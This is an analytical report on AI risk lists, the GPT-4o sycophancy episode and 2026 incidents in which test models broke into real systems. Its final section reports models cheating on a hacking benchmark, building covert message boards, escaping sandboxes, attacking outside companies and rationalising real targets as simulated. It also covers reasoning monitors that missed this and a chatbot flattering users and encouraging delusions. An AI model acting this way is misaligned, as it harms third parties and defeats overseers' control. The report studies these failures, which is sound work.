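- **Nuclear and Radiological:** helping someone make one of these weapons.

OpenAI also said what it might do in the meantime. If a model may be sandbagging, for example, OpenAI can assume the highest plausible score instead of the one it measured. This is a sensible way to deal with a poor test, and OpenAI could have used something similar for persuasion.

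Some evidence suggests that being on the research list matters. By May 2026 OpenAI had written provisional levels for loss of control that mention underperforming on tests, inserting hidden flaws into software and evading monitors, all of which belong to subjects from the 2025 list. It had written none for manipulation. Laws in Europe and California also cover loss of control, so the research list may be only part of the reason. A danger can also leave the tracked list even when a test for it exists. In 2023 OpenAI tracked autonomous replication as part of model autonomy, and METR had already tested models for it. In 2025 OpenAI moved it to the research list because it thought the explanation of how replication would cause severe harm was not developed enough.

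Listing a risk does not guarantee that it is tested well either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the 2025 revision, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations. Readers had to look for those details in the system cards.

### How manipulation returned

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice for the European Commission, which published it on July 10, 2025. The code gives those developers one way to comply with the Act. The experts who led the work on safety assumed that the code's strictest part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

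CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says companies following the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The text emphasizes many-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

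OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. Under the Code, high speed and difficulty of reversal are "contributing characteristics", which make a risk more serious but are not required, so a slow harm can qualify. The Code's examples of what companies should consider include public mental health, discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The drafters also invoked the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, which is nearly the opposite of requiring a measure first.

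The Code also excludes some risks, because a systemic risk must be "specific to" capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company could argue that flattering or isolating users falls outside the Code, however many people it affects, because older, weaker chatbots can do it too.

OpenAI published its response, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It is OpenAI's compliance document under Californian law and the public summary of the longer framework that the EU Code requires. It includes the Code's four risk categories, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore brought manipulation back in a document about legal duties but kept the criteria that had excluded it.

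The new document has three levels of capability for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control. In a paragraph on harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may be the best way to handle these risks. But the Code requires measurable levels for each of its four named risks. A company may use another standard where levels are unsuitable, but only for risks outside those four. OpenAI may have given regulators more detail, but the public version doesn't show how manipulative a model would have to be before OpenAI held it back.

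OpenAI also narrowed the definition to focus on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its version omits the Code's references to beliefs, long conversations and people who don't realize they are being influenced. Monitoring suits the narrower version well because a campaign needs many accounts, which investigators can sometimes connect, and no test before release could show who will run one. When a model gradually talks a single user into something, there are no accounts to connect, and a trial before release is a better way to find the problem.

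A company can test a model before release and also monitor its use afterward. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office met the companies that had signed the Code to discuss evidence from real use. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes this evidence as a possible complement to testing before release, while OpenAI prefers to treat monitoring as a substitute for that testing.

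### The lists compared

The companies revise their lists often, so each row has a date. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| List | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control, or AI that improves AI | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement; replication under research | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without levels |
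| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Under study | AI research | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | AI research; loss of control under study | Yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Loss of control | No separate category |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California, September 2025 | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Evading human control | No |

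Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped it. Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to address risks "in proportion to their severity". OpenAI also claimed to rank risks by severity but made the opposite decision. The two companies' models were similar enough that their capabilities do not easily explain the difference, which more likely reflects how each company defined severe harm and whose research it had to draw on. Google had its own researchers working on manipulation, and the EU Code had appeared two months earlier.

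California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI adopted this threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework, but with "fatalities" in place of deaths and serious injuries. The threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

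California's threshold covers only harm from a "single incident", and that limit matters as much as the number. Deaths would pass the threshold if a model helped one attacker kill 51 people, but not if its bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate homes. The law also applies only to certain kinds of event, such as expert-level help with a weapon, or conduct by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A lawmaker could reasonably prefer this narrow definition because it is easier to enforce and leaves other harms to consumer protection and negligence law. But under this definition, lowering the threshold did not add slow harms to the list.

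### Who borrowed from whom

The agreement on biological weapons and cyberattacks is less impressive because the labs borrowed from METR and from one another. METR proposed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, Anthropic adopted it, and OpenAI acknowledged such policies in its first framework. In 2025 OpenAI credited Meta with partly inspiring its five criteria and said that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's.

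Meta's framework, published two months before OpenAI's revision, had four criteria that closely match OpenAI's: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta did not list measurability separately, but its plausibility criterion required that someone could simulate the threat. OpenAI made measurability a separate criterion, which gave testing more prominence.

The EU Code says that its four risks were chosen taking "international approaches" into account. OpenAI then copied much of the Code in turn. OpenAI's descriptions of CBRN threats and cyberattacks repeat the Code's phrases about lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Its description of loss of control also includes California's list of crimes.

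So the eight rows of the table are not eight independent judgments that the same dangers matter most. Borrowing is often sensible, since a company may do better by copying a careful list than by starting from nothing, and a shared list lets outsiders compare companies. The listed dangers may also be the right ones. But a list copied from an earlier one adds little evidence that they are, and a danger missing from the first lists is likely to be missing from the rest.

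### Chinese tests for political content

China's main testing standard for generative AI has a very different list. A government standards committee issued the standard in 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in what a model writes, under five headings. The first covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. Others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health.

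A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the eight risks under the political heading, 50 on each kind of discrimination, and 20 on each of the other risks. Assessors try at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of another set that includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and heroes.

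"Harming the national image" is at least as vague as manipulation, but Chinese officials wanted companies to be answerable for it, so they made it testable by having people write questions and setting a pass mark. This is strong evidence that vague dangers can be tested. However, a high score on such a test shows only that a model gives answers the assessors accept, and those answers may not be true or protect anyone.

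Like the Western lists, a separate Chinese framework for AI safety, which officials updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control. But that framework is guidance, while companies must pass the content tests before they offer a chatbot to the public.

### Two government institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks including societal harms such as bias and misinformation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech.

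Four months later, the U.S. Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026, *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*). In its announcement, the department assigned the center to evaluate cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, along with foreign AI systems. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the center's parent agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's guide to managing AI risk.

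These changes followed elections and new ministers' priorities more closely than any discovery about the risks. Bias was no harder to measure in 2025 than when Buolamwini and Gebru tested face recognition software. The American center still tested political content, and like the Chinese committee, it built a test for the speech that worried its own government. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did.

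The British institute's researchers published their very large experiment on political persuasion after the institute was renamed. People who already had the skills, the data and an interest in the subject kept working on it, which is some evidence that expertise can outlast a change in official categories. That expertise may not last long if the institute hires for the risks on its new list.

### Whether law corrects the lists

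The EU Code seems to have led OpenAI to correct its list. The company had publicly concluded that manipulation did not belong in its framework. Thirteen months later, without reporting any new evidence of harm or any new test, it listed manipulation in a document it said was meant to meet legal requirements. A company can easily shorten a voluntary list, as OpenAI had done, but it can't simply remove one of the Code's four risks if it wants the Code's legal benefits.

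But the correction was shallow, because manipulation got a heading and a narrower definition but no risk level that could stop a launch. The Code also requires companies to search for risks beyond the ones it names, through "open-ended testing" for unexpected behavior and attention to serious incidents. OpenAI's public framework still has exactly the four categories that the Code names. If the search had worked as intended, at least one company would probably have added something about mental health or discrimination. OpenAI might have considered those and rejected them for good reasons, but the public document does not record that.

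Law can also make an early list harder to change. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. California's law provides for an annual review of which companies and models it covers, but not of which risks count as catastrophic. AI models change much faster than either review schedule. Meta refused to sign the Code, so its own list could stay short.

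Abdu and Jacobs argue that a formal standard normally depends on agreement among experts in the subject, such as specialists in privacy or consumer protection. AI evaluations draw on the authority of standards, but the companies that sell the models often design the tests. Policymakers who rely on such tests shift authority toward AI experts, even on questions about elections or medicine. OpenAI's treatment of manipulation fits this argument, because European experts chose the category and OpenAI decided how to define it and whether to measure it. The Code partly counters this shift by requiring evaluation teams to include people who know the risk itself, which for manipulation would mean psychologists or political scientists as well as engineers.

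A law that named a risk category and required a particular test would give companies less discretion, but it would also lock in a method that might soon be out of date. A middle course is to require companies to publish a test and threshold of their choice for each named risk, so that outsiders can criticize the choice. The Code already calls for measurable levels, so regulators could achieve much of this by enforcing it and publishing the results.

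OpenAI could go further on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models are getting better at cyberattacks, a risk the framework already tracks. Whether the new version sets a threshold for manipulation will show if the European list has changed the tests that can stop a launch or only the paperwork that accompanies it.

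## 2025–2026: Flattery and emotional dependence, which launch tests did not cover

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, nine days after publishing its April 2025 framework, which left out persuasion. The updated model was very sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. OpenAI's old persuasion tests would probably have missed this, because they measured whether a model could change people's opinions, and a sycophantic model reinforces the opinions people already have.

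### From launch to rollback

OpenAI gave the sequence of events in its account of May 2, 2025:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Offline evaluations looked good, and the users in a small A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch. |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reached all users. |
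| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |

OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not announced it in advance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. ChatGPT praised a deliberately disgusting business idea. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted the user was a messenger from God.

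OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before launch, in far fewer conversations than users had afterward, which suggests that the flattery was common. Users' screenshots alone would not show this, because with hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare failure will produce a few alarming ones. A modest set of test prompts would probably have found the flattery.

### Why approval data missed the flattery

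OpenAI trains its chat models partly on reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

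An invented example shows how that can happen. A user wants to quit a steady job to sell a product that nobody has asked for. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal, and 50 percent of users give it a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.6, and 80 percent approve. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the two replies earn

$$\text{candid: } 0.8(1-w)+0.5w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w)+0.8w$$

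When *w*, the weight on ratings, is 0.1, the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.62. When *w* is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes at 0.4, so a team could produce a flattering model just by giving ratings a little too much weight.

An A/B test relies partly on the same ratings. In the example, approval rises from 50 to 80 percent and the team sees a big improvement. The test can't show that approval is a bad guide to users' welfare, because approval is its measure of success.

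Outside researchers later measured approval and harm in the same people. In 2025 Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test that recorded only the ratings would have favored the sycophantic model despite the harm.

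Ratings are still worth collecting because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But labs also need a measure that doesn't depend on what the user enjoyed, such as an independent reader's judgment of the advice. OpenAI first responded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by promising to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with a lonely user who stays satisfied for months while losing touch with friends.

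### Which steps failed

OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But nobody had turned that instruction into a scored test for releases. OpenAI also didn't explicitly ask its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style, which they didn't recognize as the problem their colleagues had been discussing.

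The testers' unease also could not stop the launch. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than a few testers' impressions, much as NASA had before the Challenger launch.

Emotional reliance on chatbots had moved further through the five steps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o has a provision on the subject. ConductAtlas' archive entry *GPT-4o System Card (PDF)* (2026) lists it under over-reliance and anthropomorphization (treating a machine as a person). In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which heavier daily use was associated with greater loneliness and dependence on the chatbot. The company therefore had a name for the problem, ways to measure it, and researchers working on it. Yet it acknowledged in May that this research had not "become part of the deployment process", so its launch team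 could have approved the update without looking at any results on emotional reliance.

OpenAI's launch-blocking tests were aimed mostly at malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch flattery or emotional dependence. A user who says they plan to stop taking medication isn't malicious, and a warm reply contains no forbidden instructions.

### Press reports and lawsuits

In June 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Kashmir Hill into people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. According to Georgetown Law, the chatbot told one man to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and take more ketamine. Another man, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot and died after charging at police with a knife. Georgetown Law notes that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem before the April update and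 remained one after the rollback.

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI that August. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him over a period of months. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case involving an American teenager, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek help.

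More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, which she blames on the chatbot's design. In July, a California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

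Two days before that, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the evidence. At the end of 2026 the October cases were still in their first weeks, and the complaints' statements about ChatGPT's part in each injury remain allegations.

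Lawsuits are a poor way to learn how often a chatbot hurts people. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and a court decides only what caused one person's injury. But courts can order a company to hand over documents. Georgetown Law lists questions those documents might answer, including who approved the April update, how it had scored, and what score OpenAI required. The documents might also show whether anyone had weighed the harm of flattery against other risks and decided it could wait.

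### Counting users in distress

OpenAI published its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They give the share of each week's users whose conversations contain certain signs. The number of people depends on how many use ChatGPT, which OpenAI put at 500 million a week in April 2025 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put at 800 million that October:

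| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | If 500 million | If 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

Headlines such as *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* are based on the higher total. One person can show more than one sign, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once.

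The estimates are also fragile, because a detector for a rare condition will flag many people who don't have it. Suppose that 300 of every million users are psychotic or manic, and a detector finds 270 of them but also flags 400 others. It then reports 670 per million, or about 0.07 percent, which is more than twice the true rate. A detector that missed more cases could underestimate it. The figures also count people who seem to be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse, and any service with this many users will have some who are suicidal.

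The counts still made a difference to launch teams. Before October 2025, a manager could think of an emotionally dependent user as an odd exception, but the company's own estimate then put the number of such users in the hundreds of thousands.

### What the new tests found

OpenAI announced at the same time that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the baseline tests for future models. It was already testing for suicide and self-harm. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach.

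The company then ran the new tests on a model it had already released. In *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it compared the default ChatGPT model of August 15 with an update of October 3. The scores give the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies:

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
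| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |

The August model did far worse on the two failures that OpenAI had not been testing for than on any of the 11 it had. Part of that gap exists because staff built the new tests around cases that existing models handled badly. But they had built the older tests the same way, and had since had time to train models to do better on them. The scores show how much a company can improve within weeks once it has a score to improve. They don't mean that ChatGPT gave bad answers to 73 percent of troubled users in August, since the prompts were deliberately hard.

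Eden's account of the war planners predicted that a lab that paid for psychological expertise would soon have a workable measure. OpenAI had one about six months after the sycophancy episode. The measure is imperfect, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of replies. But crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers had agreed even less often about which replies were helpful and harmless, yet labs trained chatbots on those labels.

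By 2026 OpenAI was testing whole conversations, with another model playing a troubled user who reacts to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives the percentage of the chatbot's messages that followed policy:

| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
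| Emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

These figures can look better than they are, because they count messages and not conversations. If each reply had an independent 3.9 percent chance of breaking the policy on emotional reliance, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply about 55 percent of the time:

$$1-0.961^{20}\approx 0.55$$

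Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share is likely to be lower, but OpenAI doesn't give it.

On self-harm, the share of bad replies tripled, from 3.3 percent to 9.9 percent for Sol, and OpenAI called the increase statistically significant. It released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments. This was a better reason than the one it had in April 2025, since the experiments measured bad replies and not just user satisfaction. But they may have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. An experiment with 200,000 messages for each model (an invented number, since the company doesn't report the real one) would include about 100 such messages per model. If the old model answered 1 percent of those badly and the new one 3 percent,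 OpenAI would be comparing one bad reply with three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The decision doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, because the company could reasonably doubt a test made of deliberately difficult simulations. But OpenAI published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what score would have stopped the release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next major model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation.

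The August card has no section on sycophancy, although the GPT-5 card a year earlier reported a score for it. OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result. Anthropic reports on sycophancy as part of its alignment assessments. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging or moralizing ones. Measuring both is sensible, because a developer can easily make a model less flattering by making it unpleasant. Anthropic also found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, a problem it says it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt.

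### Harm that builds over months

Suppose that an evening chat with a companionable bot makes a user 1 percent less likely to call a friend the next day, and that the effect compounds. After 180 evenings the user's chance of calling has fallen to

$$0.99^{180}\approx 0.16$$

of what it was. The user now makes about one call for every six before. Yet a grader could read all 180 conversations without finding a reply that broke a rule.

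Testing the effect of one conversation on real people would hardly help. If half of users would normally call a friend the next day, a 1 percent reduction lowers that share from 50 to 49.5 percent. To detect so small a change, a trial would need about

$$\frac{16\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.005^2}=160{,}000$$

people in each group. A trial that followed people for six months would need far fewer, because by then the difference would be large. Real effects might fade instead of compounding, or a chatbot might give a shy person the confidence to call more often. Only following people over time would reveal which.

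Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that static tests before release cannot in principle detect dependence on a chatbot, because the harm accumulates over months. They add that red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who may not anticipate how a child or a confused older person would read a reply. They also think companies put off work on slow harms because these are hard to trace to a product. The paper reports no new tests, but it suggests measures such as how long users take to end a session and how much of their social contact is with the chatbot.

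OpenAI's simulated conversations partly answer this criticism, since they can reveal a model that becomes more possessive as a conversation goes on. But because the users are simulated, the tests can't show whether talking to the model leads people to lose friends. They measure whether the model's replies follow a policy, and researchers still have to find out whether such replies leave real people better off.

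Some risks are also visible only across separate chats. A user might mention despair on Monday and ask an apparently harmless question on Thursday. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry such context into later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. The company doesn't give the earlier rate, which could have risen from 50 percent to about 70, or from 20 to about 28. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, the failure for which a record of many conversations would be most useful.

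A company could run a long trial by keeping a random group of users on the old model for six months, then asking them and users of the new model about their lives. This would delay an improvement for some people, and the company might have replaced both models by the end. OpenAI's trial with MIT shows that a month-long trial is feasible. Its results could inform the design of the next model, even if they came too late for the one tested.

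### Difficulty, severity or culture

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the difficulty of measuring it doesn't explain why. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests, one of them from Anthropic. In a typical test, researchers ask a model a question with and without the user's opinion attached, and count how often the answer shifts toward that opinion. Researchers had also tested whether models praise writing more when the user claims to like it. These tests didn't cover a person hearing radio signals, so OpenAI would have had to write some prompts itself. But the existing tests were free, and a model that had become much more flattering would probably have done worse on them.

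A better rival explanation is that flattery seemed less severe than other risks. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A manager who considered flattery an annoyance could reasonably have put cyberattacks first. But OpenAI has not published any comparison of the harms made at that time, and it did not release its first estimates of how many users were at risk until October. If its staff believed the harm was small, they could have been right only by luck.

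It may also have been an ordinary mistake. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and any review process eventually misses something. The August 2025 model's scores count against that explanation. More than three months after promising to treat personal advice with great care, OpenAI launched GPT-5 without release tests for emotional reliance or delusions. The company said at the time that it was working on better tests, so the delay may reflect how long good tests take to build, but it did not postpone the launch until they were ready.

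The cultural explanation has two parts, shared categories and commercial pressure. The first fits the facts well, because OpenAI's tests that could block a launch were designed for attackers, and its research on emotional reliance belonged to a separate program. Commercial pressure is harder to establish. Georgetown Law lists signs of it, such as the departure of nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI and a *Financial Times* report that the company had cut the time for safety testing. But many of those researchers worked on controlling future systems, and nobody has shown that they would have written a test for flattery. OpenAI's decision to go ahead with the launch because users liked the product is stronger evidence of a commercial incentive.

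Whatever the cause, the habit was less fixed than the war planners' neglect of fire. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, had new tests within six months, and by 2026 had begun publishing system cards for routine ChatGPT updates. The changes came amid bad publicity and the first lawsuits, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was mainly learning about the harm or protecting its reputation. The Preparedness Framework still does not cover emotional reliance, because its five criteria favor sudden and irreversible harm.

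## 2026: Real break-ins during security tests, and how they were classified

Cybersecurity was on nearly every official list of AI risks, and the leading labs heavily tested how well models could break into computers. During these tests in 2026, several models broke into real computers outside the tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether the fault lay in the test equipment or in the models.

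### What OpenAI disclosed

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals so that it could measure their full hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the models had searched for a way to cheat on it.

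OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) adds that some of the tasks may have had no known solution. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone had improvised a message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

OpenAI had seen this behavior before. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July heavy agent activity brought down a shared internal service. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew of and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board, and within days the agents had made a new one. OpenAI treated the outage as a security problem and made sensible repairs, but nobody asked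 why the agents were behaving that way.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

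OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. All three came from capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional organization's network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

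The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's systems and took user data | Real, but presumably part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used one firm's leaked login details | Simulated |
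| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Simulated at first, then real, at which point it stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's systems after failing to abort a broken task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

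That result is reassuring only if Claude judges such transcripts well. Anthropic separately tested one of its standing monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which kept describing the internet as simulated, and about 50 percent when it could not. The wide search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so the reasoning did not prevent detection in that case.

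Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Why Anthropic changed its judgment

On July 30 Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself tends to do things its developer doesn't want. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told they were offline and had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as simulated. It also said that none had pursued a goal of its own and that the newest model had stopped once it recognized a real target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a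 testing partner had left the environment online.

The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of its hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had connected the exercise to the internet on purpose, so the earlier explanation, a configuration mistake, could not account for what the model did.

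By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. On September 9, Anthropic called the behavior misaligned and named two faults: biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic added that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

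Several experiments supported the new judgment. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified real systems in about 1 percent of its actions.

Researchers also planted stronger signs that the internet was real, then reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. If an honest mistake about its surroundings had caused its behavior, correcting the mistake should have changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route,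 and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

Reminding Mythos 5 of the exercise's limits worked well only if the reminder was recent. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The reruns also weakened one of the company's main reasons for optimism in July. When researchers restarted the internal research model from the moment it had backed away from a real target, it backed away again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so its good behavior the first time was probably luck.

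Opus 4.7, by contrast, already treated the company as real, so more evidence made no difference. It engaged with the company's systems in about two-thirds of reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut that rate to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. This suggests that Opus 4.7 needs to learn to check for permission, whereas Mythos 5 needs to respond better to evidence it has already noticed.

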